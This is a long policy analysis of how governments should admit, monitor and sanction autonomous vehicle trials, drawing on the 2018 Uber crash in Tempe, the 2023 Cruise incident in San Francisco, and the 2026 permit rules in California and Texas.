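The one-second delay probably mattered less than the limits Uber had placed on braking. Judging by its recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the delay began. Tempe police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which gives 68 feet from 43 mph. Full braking at that instant could just have stopped the car in time if the brakes had reached full force at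 once. But Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g, which lengthens the stopping distance to 87 feet. It had also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the brakes needed about 1.4 seconds to reach the cap. With both limits in place, the impact would still have been at roughly 30 to 35 mph without the delay.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not able to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing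 organisation, got a similar one in closed-course tests with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

That left the safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. This time she looked down for about five seconds and looked up only a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond.

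Until autumn 2017, Uber also put a second employee in the passenger seat to log unusual events. That September and October, it gave both jobs to the driver, after a new tablet made the logging simpler. The company told investigators that this allowed it to run more cars. But the driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and there was no colleague to notice if the driver was using a phone.

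### What a reviewer might have seen

Uber would have had to disclose some of these failures in answer to fairly ordinary questions, though the right questions look more obvious in hindsight. The disabled emergency braking would have been the easiest to find, since Uber and Volvo both knew about it and a reviewer needed only to ask which of the car's factory safety systems Uber had disabled. Disabling it broke no federal standard, because federal rules did not require emergency braking.

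A reviewer could also have asked who was responsible for safety. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also managed safety, although he had no experience in safety management. A reviewer can easily spot a missing safety plan, but a company can write one for an application and then ignore it.

An application would also have disclosed the use of a single safety driver, but only if Uber had filed it after making that change. If Arizona had required an application when Uber arrived in December 2016, Uber would truthfully have listed two people in each car. It removed the second person about nine months later. Arizona would have learned of the change through a permit only if the permit required Uber to report such changes or get approval for them first.

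A reviewer would have found the braking rules harder to judge. Asking what the car did when a collision was imminent should have revealed that it briefly suppressed braking, but Uber could have defended this with some justification, because a test car that brakes hard for phantom obstacles is also dangerous. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable. The danger came from combining it with weak automatic braking, no factory braking system as backup and one unsupervised driver, so an official who checked each item separately might have approved them all.

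Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare safety drivers for this, and the drivers told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. A reviewer who compared the hazards in the training course with those the software could predict would easily have seen the gap. The loss of tracking history was deeper in the software, and an official would be unlikely to find it by reviewing documents, but a track test in which someone walked a bicycle across the car's path might have revealed it.

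An application to test would probably have given a state false reassurance about safety drivers using their phones. Uber banned phones at the wheel, pointed a camera at each driver and said that managers checked the video at random. The checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct, and the company could not document how often it made them. It still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, retraining nine and dismissing nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the driver involved before the Tempe crash. A state would have needed to inspect the company's records during the trial to discover these problems.

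### Whether stricter rules would have prevented it

The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the safety driver's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and "insufficient oversight" by Arizona's transport department.

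This order does not show how much each factor mattered. Decades of research have found that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines, so a trial that depends on one person doing it for hours is likely to produce a distracted driver eventually. Board member Jennifer Homendy put more of the responsibility on government, calling the lack of regulation "a major failing" by both the federal government and Arizona, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*.

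Blaming Arizona's leniency for the death requires showing that a stricter state would have made Uber test differently. Uber was also testing in San Francisco, Pittsburgh and Toronto at the time. All its 2017 Volvos ran the same driving system, so cars with the same faults were presumably driving in San Francisco under a California permit. The NTSB also describes the switch to one safety driver as a change in company practice and doesn't suggest that it applied only in Arizona.

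California's permit for tests with a safety driver required more than Arizona did. The company had to give its drivers special training and test the cars under controlled conditions first, and the driver had to be in control of the car or actively monitoring it. Uber had a training course of at least three weeks, and its own rules already required drivers to watch the road. None of the conditions the NTSB lists covered emergency braking, disabled factory systems or the number of people in the car. California officials might have found these problems by asking for more information before approving an application, which the rules allowed, but they were not required to check for them.

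California also required companies to report crashes and, each year, how often the automated system had disengaged, which would have given the state some evidence to examine. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents across its sites while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The test car struck something in only two. These figures do not obviously predict a pedestrian's death, but an official who noticed the rear-end collisions might have wondered whether the cars were braking too abruptly and asked what Uber was doing about it, and an honest answer would have included the suppression.

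The disengagement reports are less useful and may do harm. A company that wants to report fewer disengagements can let its system keep driving in situations where a more cautious developer would have handed control to the driver. The NTSB repeated this criticism and added that no comprehensive study had examined whether any state's rules made testing safer.

Pennsylvania would have been no stricter before the crash, because it had not yet issued guidance on testing. The Tempe crash strongly influenced the guidance it published in July 2018. Under that guidance, a company testing above 25 mph needs either two people in the car or one with enhanced training. The scheme was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied, and officials asked each of them for more documents or explanation. These requests show that reviewers do find gaps in applications, but not how many of those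 gaps concerned safety.

California's rules at the time would probably not have prevented the crash. The kind of review that the NTSB later recommended might have, because Uber would have had to explain how it dealt with inattentive drivers, and experts would have judged its answer before testing began. On this evidence, Uber's move to Arizona was clearly jurisdiction shopping, but it probably did not let the company escape a rule that would have saved a life.

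Arizona's leniency may also have contributed by attracting more testing. If a faulty system is equally likely to kill someone on each mile it drives, deaths are most likely where it drives most, whatever the local rules. Tempe was a large site for Uber, and its cars had driven the route where the crash happened about 50,000 times. Without Uber's mileage in each city, nobody can tell how much risk the relocation added to Arizona's roads.

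### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing at all its sites on March 19, the day after the crash. Ducey suspended its right to test in Arizona on March 26, when its cars had already been off the road for a week. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May.

Uber resumed testing on December 20, 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. It now had a Pennsylvania permit and two people in each car, which was more than the state required at that speed. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and reported it to a supervisor. Uber had also dropped the suppression and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. It changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which shows that engineers could have solved the incompatibility earlier. When Uber simulated the crash with software from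 September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber ran this simulation itself, and its engineers knew in advance what the car would meet.

The NTSB made six recommendations. The formal status classifications below come from a letter from the NTSB (2023), and the closing dates come from the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* page as of August 2026.

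| Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed April 2024 |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash, and urge them to require applications and expert review | Closed December 2020 as acceptable |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers | Awaiting a response in March 2023, no closure listed by August 2026 |
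| Arizona | Have experts evaluate applications before granting a permit | The same |
| NHTSA | Require developers to submit a safety self-assessment | Response unacceptable in March 2023, no closure listed by August 2026 |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments for adequate safeguards | The same |

The two closures reveal little about how states now oversee trials. One recommendation concerned a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. Another developer had bought Uber's self-driving division before the NTSB closed it. To satisfy the other recommendation, the motor vehicle association, which represents state and local officials, only had to inform and encourage its members, which it could do without any state changing its rules.

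The NTSB had asked for responses within 90 days but was still waiting for Arizona's more than three years later. In October 2018 Ducey had set up an institute to research automated vehicles and develop policy recommendations, but by the time of the crash report the state had not changed its testing requirements, so another developer could have run the same trial with the same staffing. In 2021 the legislature put much of the March 2018 order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. Arizona has since added crash reporting, but Ahsan and colleagues' comparison of state rules found that it still relied on self-certification in January 2026.

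In its reply, the federal regulator declined to make self-assessments mandatory because developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information for safety (NHTSA, 2020). It called the voluntary approach the quickest route to transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider once there was more agreement. The objection has some merit, since a federal approval based on poor criteria could give states false confidence. But even without an agreed measure of safe driving, an official could notice that a company has disabled its emergency brakes. The voluntary approach had also produced few self-assessments. By the time of the crash report, 16 developers had submitted one, while California had approved 62 testing permits. Uber submitted its first in November 2018, after the crash.

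In January 2025 NHTSA (2025) proposed a national review programme called AV STEP, but it was also voluntary, so it would have fallen short of the recommendations. The agency withdrew the plan on June 26, 2026. It expected few companies to join, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car industry association had warned that the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits of membership for most potential applicants, while the National Safety Council had wanted the programme to be mandatory. Both comments point to the weakness of a voluntary review, which developers can decline if they find it burdensome.

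Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* reports that NHTSA is developing performance tests and standards for how self-driving cars should behave. The Transportation Secretary's letter of July 2026, which also called for federal power to override state laws, asked for "mandatory Safety Management Systems", Holland & Knight reported. Other developers would then have to do what the NTSB had asked of Uber. But unless the government also checks those systems, a company could again have good written rules while nobody watches the video.

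## What to require before a driverless vehicle test starts

New rules for admitting driverless vehicles took effect in 2026 in California and Texas, two major hosts of testing. Of the two sets of rules, only California's come close to the expert review that the NTSB recommended after the Tempe crash. A developer in California must complete each stage of testing before it can apply for the next, and must explain why its vehicle is safe. In Texas, the operator signs a set of statements and the state authorizes it to operate.

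### California's staged permits

A developer begins with a permit to test with a safety driver. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the developer to identify each vehicle, the version of its driving software, and each safety driver. Each driver must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that hurt anyone. A conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the past ten years disqualifies a driver. The developer must also certify that each driver has completed its training course and send the state an outline of the course.

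The main new document is a description of the safety case. It covers 14 subjects, ten of which apply while a safety driver is on board. Two of those ten relate directly to what went wrong at Uber. The developer must describe its safety management system (Uber had none) and give examples of how the system dealt with safety incidents. The description "may include" changes to the original vehicle and how they affect its safety features, such as disabled emergency braking. Because that part is optional, an official should ask about it directly.

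Officials see a developer's argument but not all the evidence behind it, which may be too technical and bulky to submit, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The document also states that no single standard exists for automated driving, so each developer explains which standards it followed. The department has ten business days to say whether the application is complete. It then reviews the contents, with no deadline, and may consult outside experts.

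It is not yet clear how thorough this review will be. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), written for the first draft of the rules, said that officials would check the safety case for completeness at the application stage and consult it again after incidents. But the final rules call for a "substantive review", and Covington expects officials to evaluate the argument itself. A host that copies California should first decide who is qualified to read a safety case, because the document offers little protection if no qualified person reads it.

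To remove the safety driver, the developer needs a second permit. It can apply after driving at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 in a heavy vehicle. The application must report the past year's system failures, crashes and hard-braking events, and describe the conditions in which the vehicle can operate and how it will stop safely if the system fails. The developer must tell local authorities in writing which roads it will use, when, and with how many vehicles. It must also give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with the vehicle and a telephone line that someone answers within 30 seconds.

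The developer must then test its vehicles over the same distance again with nobody at the wheel before it can apply for the last permit, which allows commercial deployment. Before granting that permit, the department must notify the public and find that the testing has shown no "unreasonable risk", a term Covington notes the rules do not define.

Much of this is still self-certification. The developer certifies that the vehicle can operate without a driver and that its system is designed to obey traffic law, and the application does not include a state-run driving test. California adds a record that an official can compare with those claims.

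The rules are weaker on changes made after the state issues a permit. Seven kinds of change to a driverless test require new approval and more miles with a safety driver (25,000 for a light vehicle and 250,000 for a heavy one). They include a new area, a new type of road, different hours and an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed, but not new driving software. The department records the software version when the developer applies, though in its 2025 reasons it describes this as only "a marker in time" because versions change so often.

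The department also dropped a proposal to require developers to submit a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change. Commenters had objected that "material" was unclear and that the requirement would be burdensome. If a company in California today went from two people per car to one, as Uber did in 2017, it would have to report any material change to its driver training. But it would not have to update its safety case until it renewed its permit, up to two years later, unless officials asked for an update. A host could close this gap with a short list of changes that developers must report in advance, such as fewer people in the vehicle, a disabled safety feature or a major revision of the braking software.

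### What Texas asks an operator to certify

Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, a company needs authorization to carry goods or passengers commercially with no human driver. The company supplies its contact details and a description of its vehicles. It or the manufacturer must also state that each vehicle:

- can comply with Texas traffic and vehicle law
- has a recording device that the manufacturer installed
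- has a driving system that complies with federal law, including federal vehicle standards
- can reach a stable stop if the driving system fails
- has a Texas registration and title
- has the insurance the law requires

The company also certifies that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety its plan for emergency crews. There is no fee, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026).

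An official could confirm the registration, insurance and recording device from documents or by looking at the vehicle. Only testing can establish whether the vehicle can obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure, and the state does not ask for test results. It also does not require a minimum mileage, a crash history, a safety case or details of the remote staff. Once officials verify that the application is complete, the department "shall approve" it, so they apparently cannot refuse it because they doubt one of the company's statements. The authorization never expires, though the company must report material changes to its paperwork within 30 days.

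The rule does not cover most testing. It exempts tests with a safety driver, and a driverless vehicle needs authorization only if it carries property or passengers "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise". A developer therefore seems to need no authorization to test an empty driverless truck on the interstate. The truck must still meet the six conditions, but nobody has to tell the state that it does. Free passenger rides are less clear, since a company that offers them to build a market is arguably furthering its business. Texas may not learn of a system until it starts commercial service, after the riskiest part of its development.

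Even this light requirement gave the public new information. When enforcement began on May 28, 2026, the state's website listed 577 Waymo vehicles and 42 from Tesla, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). This was the first official count of Tesla's robotaxis, although the service had been running for almost a year. Until then, outsiders had to rely on estimates or on what Tesla chose to disclose.

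A fleet count helps readers interpret incident figures. Five crashes would be about one for every eight of Tesla's cars but fewer than one for every hundred of Waymo's. Miles driven would be a better measure, since a fleet count treats a car that sits in a depot the same as one that is driven all day. The list also leaves out any test vehicle that does not need authorization. Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) explains that members of the public can now check whether a company has authorization and report safety concerns on the same website.

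### Miles driven in another state

California lets developers of heavy trucks count up to 400,000 miles driven in other jurisdictions toward the 500,000 they must complete with a safety driver. A similar allowance applies at the driverless stage, but the rules contain none for cars. Covington calculates that a truck developer needs a million miles before deployment, including 200,000 in California. *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026) puts the California minimum at 100,000 miles in total, but the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets a separate 100,000-mile minimum for the driverless stage, which supports Covington's figure.

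Allowing out-of-state miles to count is reasonable in principle. A truck's brakes work the same way in either state, and repeating 400,000 miles would cause delay and expose more people to an unfinished system. But the miles may come from a state that supervised none of them, and people on that state's roads bear the risk of the tests California uses as evidence.

If a truck drives n miles without a certain kind of failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure happens less than about once every n/3 miles, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Half a million miles without the failure would put the rate below one in 167,000 miles. If the miles driven elsewhere are no guide to driving in California, the remaining 100,000 put it only below one in 33,000. Fatal crashes are much rarer than either figure, so neither total can show that a truck is safe enough. The miles are mainly useful for exposing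 more common faults, so the record of what went wrong is more important than the total.

**Comparable roads.** California accepts out-of-state miles driven in the same operating conditions as those planned in the state, or comparable ones. The department's final reasons define comparable conditions as similar in road type, speed, lane use, climate, signs and markings, and officials will judge the evidence. They should also ask for the miles broken down by gradient, weather and time of day. In September 2026, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026). The main route crosses a mountain pass with long, steep descents, and driving on a flat Texas interstate would not test a truck on those. The regulator could require the developer to cover any missing conditions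 in its 100,000 California miles.

Developers must submit reports with test miles driven outside California, but the reports do not have to identify the software version used. California does not require a breakdown by version for miles driven in the state either. A total of 400,000 miles could include many versions, and the developer may since have fixed some faults and introduced others. A regulator could ask for the mileage of each major version, a summary of what changed, and the results of running the current version on recordings of earlier incidents. It should ask the same about sensors and truck models. It should not require one unchanged version throughout, because that would discourage developers from fixing the faults they find.

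**A regulator should require full incident records.** California is stricter on this point and requires a developer to report system failures on its out-of-state miles, with a full description of the causes, as well as hard-braking events and the crash reports it sent to NHTSA. California requires the same kinds of records for driving within the state. But the out-of-state records go back only one year, and the rules are unclear about whether older miles can count. If they can, a regulator should also ask for the incidents from those years.

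Checking that the records are complete is harder. California can compare the crash reports with NHTSA's copies, but the Texas authorization does not require reports of failures or hard braking, so there may be no second record of those. The developer also decides whether to classify a safety driver's takeover as a system failure or a precaution. A regulator could request the full logs for a random sample of trips and ask the other state whether it had ever restricted the company.

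The allowance may also improve record-keeping in states with lighter rules. While driving in Texas, a developer that hopes to use those miles in California has to keep the records California requires. Texas could ask for a copy with little burden on anyone.

### One truck developer in both states

Suppose a developer has ten trucks that each drive 100,000 miles a year, or a million miles in total. California began accepting applications for heavy trucks on April 28, 2026, and Aurora and Kodiak had the first permits by mid-August (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*), so those permits took at most about three and a half months. Suppose also that each of the three permits takes that long, although the later ones require more evidence and could easily take longer.

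If the developer drives every mile in California, it spends 12 months driving and ten and a half months waiting for permits, or about 22 months in all. If a second fleet in Texas supplies the maximum number of imported miles, the California trucks need to drive for only about five weeks at each stage, and the total falls to about 13 months. The trucks can carry freight during testing, as Kodiak's do, so the time is not entirely lost.

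In Texas, the developer can start as soon as its trucks meet the six conditions. If it sets itself the same target of 500,000 miles with a safety driver, it gets there in six months. It can then run empty trucks with nobody on board, and apply for authorization when it wants to carry freight. The law sets no deadline for approval, but officials have little to review, so the whole process might take seven months. A developer that skipped this target could apply in its first week.

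California requires much more paperwork, with three applications, a safety case description for each and regular reports in between. A serious developer would do some of this work anyway. Kodiak said in September 2026 that its safety case for driverless long-haul trucking was 93% complete by its own measure and that it would launch by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Kodiak was still at the first stage in California, so that launch could not be there, and California's rules cannot be its only reason for writing a safety case.

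The states end up with very different records of the same developer.

| Stage | What California has | What Texas has |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver on board | Vehicles, software version, named drivers, training outline, safety case description, monthly failure reports | Ordinary registration and insurance records |
| Empty truck, nobody on board | All of the above, plus operating conditions, results from 500,000 miles and an emergency plan | Apparently nothing more |
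| Paid freight, nobody on board | All of the above, plus results from 500,000 driverless miles | Contact details, vehicle list, signed statements and an emergency plan |

If one of the trucks killed someone in its first week of driverless service, investigators in California could compare the crash with what the developer had told the state about its testing. Investigators in Texas would have the truck's recording device and a signed statement that the truck could comply with the law.

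A host with few staff could not run California's system, but it could improve on the Texas form by also asking how many people will be in the vehicle, which factory safety systems are off, what serious incidents the developer has had elsewhere, and which changes the developer will report before making them. Developers already know the answers, so responding would take little effort. The host should ask these questions of anyone who wants to run a vehicle with nobody on board, whether or not the trip is commercial.

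### Britain's national scheme

Britain's national government sets the safety rules, so developers cannot shop between regions for lighter ones. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The benchmark is the safety of careful and competent human drivers, which gives officials a clearer comparison than California's "unreasonable risk" standard. The Act also requires a company to take legal responsibility for how each authorized vehicle drives.

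The Act provides a separate permit for pilot passenger services. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, a veto that Texas cities do not have. In June 2025, the government said it planned to allow the first pilots in spring 2026 and to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Tests with a safety driver need no special permit, so Britain's rules for those tests are closer to Texas's than to California's.

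### Which way the rules are moving

In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions compete for business by weakening their rules. California has faced some of that pressure. In 2019 the DMV wrote that its rules had "forced" some truck developers to test in other states, and it proposed opening California's roads to lighter trucks (Streetsblog California, *CA DMV Releases Proposed Regulations for Testing Autonomous Trucks on Public Roads*, 2019). In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against heavy driverless trucks, and the department worked towards lifting the ban on them, according to Mishra (2026). Competition from Texas probably contributed. But California replaced the ban with demanding permits, and it also increased its oversight of cars, which the ban had never covered.

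Industry comments softened the final rules. The department dropped the duty to update safety cases and a requirement that truck developers list every route, which it agreed would be burdensome as fleets grew. These changes may have made the rules more workable, and the department's stated reasons do not attribute them to competition from other states.

The authorization Texas added is weaker evidence of rising standards than it looks, even though many developers were already there and could have objected or left. The sponsor's statement of purpose in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) concerns safety equipment for trucking contractors and does not mention automated vehicles. The same law forbids state agencies from discriminating against automated vehicles and lets the Public Safety Commission exempt them from particular traffic laws if it finds no risk to public safety.

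The companies' response is also evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Aurora and Kodiak could have avoided a stricter regulator by staying in Texas, but they applied in California within months of the change. Access to the California market was evidently worth the extra work. So far, though, they have accepted only the first stage, with a safety driver, and nobody knows how many truck developers will go through the driverless stages.

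The California rules may not last. *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Teamsters California, the truck drivers' union, sued the DMV in August 2026 and wants the rules repealed. According to Covington, state and federal politicians have also promised to overturn them. If the ban returned, heavy-truck developers would again have to test elsewhere.

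Both states now require more of commercial driverless operators than they did in early 2025, whereas in a race to the bottom they would require less. But two states are a small sample, and their requirements still differ widely. Texas added its rule only after driverless services had begun carrying passengers and freight. If other jurisdictions also wait that long, the earliest and least proven tests will remain the easiest to place somewhere that requires almost nothing.

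## How to watch, restrict and stop a vehicle test

An entry permit covers a trial as the developer plans it, but the plan can change within months, as Uber's staffing did in Arizona. After granting the permit, the host needs ways to find out what is happening on the road and a response that fits the problem. California was short of both information and suitable responses in 2023, when a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Several of the rules the state adopted in April 2026 seem to respond to that case.

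### What a host needs to see

The yearly disengagement reports that California DMV collected from 2014 let outsiders easily compare how often safety drivers took over because of a technology failure or other concern. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Disengagements per mile roughly tripled, which could mean that Nuro's system had become less reliable, or that Nuro had moved to busier streets or told its drivers to step in sooner.

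The California DMV dropped the reports on takeovers because they mixed precautionary and routine ones with real faults, and so gave little insight into safety. Industry had lobbied for the change. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, welcomed it but called the larger set of reports introduced with it "highly burdensome for a developing industry". Developers now file crash reports on the federal timetable and their other reports monthly.

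| Report | What triggers it | Which tests |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Any crash that the developer must report to NHTSA | All |
| System failure | The safety driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system driving reliably | Safety driver on board |
| Immobilization | The vehicle stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless |
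| Hard braking | The system cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second (6.7 mph), braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | All |
| Miles | Any autonomous driving on public roads | All, with safety-driver and driverless miles separate |

The braking threshold is about half the acceleration due to gravity. A car that brakes this hard for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, according to a study cited by the California State Assembly. The developer must also report what the system identified as the hazard, and may answer "no recognized object", so officials can find the cases where a car braked for something that wasn't there.

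Braking reports do not capture cars that fail to brake hard enough. Uber's car in Tempe slowed by no more than 6 mph before it hit Elaine Herzberg, so it would not have reached the reporting threshold. A developer could improve its figures by making its cars slower to brake, which is roughly what Uber had done. The 35 mph minimum also excludes most residential streets, and companies in commercial service do not have to file these reports.

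Before the new rules, the department learned about stalled cars only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Many of those stops might go unreported even under the new rules, because a stop is reportable only if a person has to retrieve or drive the car, and Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips. A host concerned about blocked streets would do better to count every stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane, however it ends.

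Dividing the other counts by the reported mileage gives rates. Most of these duties began around the end of August 2026, 120 days after the rules took effect, so it is too early to see trends. Outsiders may also see less than officials, because developers can redact what they consider confidential business information.

If a driverless car goes somewhere dangerous without crashing, braking hard or getting stuck, the failure might not appear in any of the five reports. For example, the car might drive into a lane that a road crew has closed. The department has to hear about such failures from the police, another agency or the public. It can then demand details from the company. The rules also let it act on credible reports from "publicly accessible platforms", which presumably include the social media posts it was already relying on.

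### The Cruise crash

San Francisco was complaining about driverless cars well before the crash. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the state's Public Utilities Commission not to let Waymo run a commercial service across the city. Its letter described emergency calls about cars that drove erratically or blocked traffic, sometimes for hours. The authority thought the true number of incidents was much higher, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice.

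In August 2023 the commission nevertheless allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV, which had not made the decision to allow the service, could suspend or revoke Cruise's permits but had no smaller penalty. It negotiated instead, and Cruise agreed to cut its fleet by half.

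On October 2 a human driver hit a woman, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It had detected her, but it misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with her pinned between its wheels, according to Fortune (2024). It dragged her 20 feet, severely injuring her. Pulling over after a minor collision is reasonable because it clears the lane, but the car apparently had no reliable way to check first that nobody was underneath it.

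The smaller fleet could not have prevented this. Halving a fleet halves the chances for a fault to cause harm, but it doesn't remove the fault from the remaining cars.

Cruise reported the crash to California regulators and NHTSA, but in early conversations with some of them it described only how the car had stopped after hitting the woman. On October 3 its staff showed officials a video over an internet connection so poor that the picture froze and went black. They had hoped the video would "speak for itself", Gizmodo reported, and they did not mention the dragging. The DMV maintains that it saw only part of the footage and that Cruise did not disclose the car's second movement. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, three weeks after the crash, according to the engineer Dan Luu's condensed version of the company's investigation.

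Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. But it was scathing about how Cruise had dealt with them, and found "a fundamental misapprehension" on the company's part, as OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports. The finding about intent deserves some caution because Cruise was paying the firm. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened their own investigations, Smart Cities Dive reported.

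Procedure matters more to a host than intent. The host should require the video file itself, because officials can replay it, whereas with a shared screen they have to trust the connection and the presenter. The host should also require a written account of everything the vehicle did until it came to rest.

Under California's new rules, the DMV can demand a full description of an incident, with video and the software version, and can suspend a company that fails to answer. But the rules require data recorders to capture sensor data only from the 30 seconds before a collision, and Cruise's worst failure came after the collision. A better rule would require the recorder to keep running until someone has confirmed that the vehicle can safely move.

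Cruise paused its driverless services in every market, and its chief executive resigned. The company never regained permission to operate cars in California without a human driver, and its robotaxi service never returned after General Motors stopped funding it.

### A suspension stops at the state line

California's suspension applied only in California. Cruise chose to stop elsewhere, as Uber had after Tempe. It remained free to put cars with safety drivers back on the road in Arizona or Texas without applying to either state first. Even the form that Texas has since introduced for commercial driverless service does not require applicants to say whether another state has suspended them.

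California is not much better able to respond to problems elsewhere. Its grounds for suspending a permit include certain federal orders but not a suspension by another state, though a catch-all clause about unreasonable risk might cover one.

There is a case for letting each state decide whether a trial can continue, but a state can't decide sensibly if it doesn't know that another state has stopped the trial. A car that struggles with San Francisco's hills may be safe in Phoenix, and if every suspension applied nationally, one overcautious official could stop a developer's work across the country. But the Cruise fault had nothing to do with San Francisco's streets, and a car that misreads a collision could drag someone in any city.

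In October 2021 one of Pony.ai's test cars in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the state quickly withdrew the company's permit. NHTSA found that tiny rounding errors could cause a diagnostic check to falsely detect a mismatch in the car's location data. The driving system then shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code at once, and NHTSA accepted the fix in a recall of three vehicles.

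A recall addresses a software fault in every state at once, but it does little about how a company runs its trial. California later gave Pony.ai's permit back on condition that it used safety drivers, then suspended it again over violations involving those drivers, which a recall would not have covered. The state restored the permit again, but Pony.ai has since moved its operations to China, where neither the state nor NHTSA has authority. The record contains no evidence that the suspensions caused the move.

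A host could protect itself by requiring every developer to disclose, at entry and within a day of any later event, each restriction that another authority has placed on it and the evidence the developer gave that authority. The requirement should also cover informal agreements. Cruise's 50% fleet cut was voluntary, so a requirement limited to suspensions would have missed the clearest warning before the crash.

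### From suspension or nothing to smaller sanctions

Before 2026, California had withdrawn testing or deployment permits from only two developers, Pony.ai and Cruise. A regulator whose only penalty is suspension tends to wait until a problem is bad enough to justify it. Waiting can be rational. Suppose a fleet produces 100 units of benefit a month and 60 of harm. Suspending it would lose a net 40 units a month, even if freeway driving accounts for 50 of the harm and only 10 of the benefit.

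| Regulator's choice | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Suspend the whole service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halve the fleet | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Ban freeway driving | 90 | 10 | 80 |

If the regulator can only suspend the service, its best choice is to leave it running, even though a small part of the service causes most of the harm. Banning the service from freeways doubles the net benefit. Halving the fleet is worse than doing nothing, because it removes good and harmful trips in the same proportion. Halving the fleet makes more sense when the regulator can't tell where the harm comes from and wants to limit it while finding out, which was roughly California's position in August 2023.

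The department can now reduce a company's fleet, limit where, when and in what weather it drives, or require a person on board. Before suspending or revoking a testing permit, it must normally give 15 days' written notice. It can skip the notice if there is an imminent hazard, which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company may demand a hearing, and it can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

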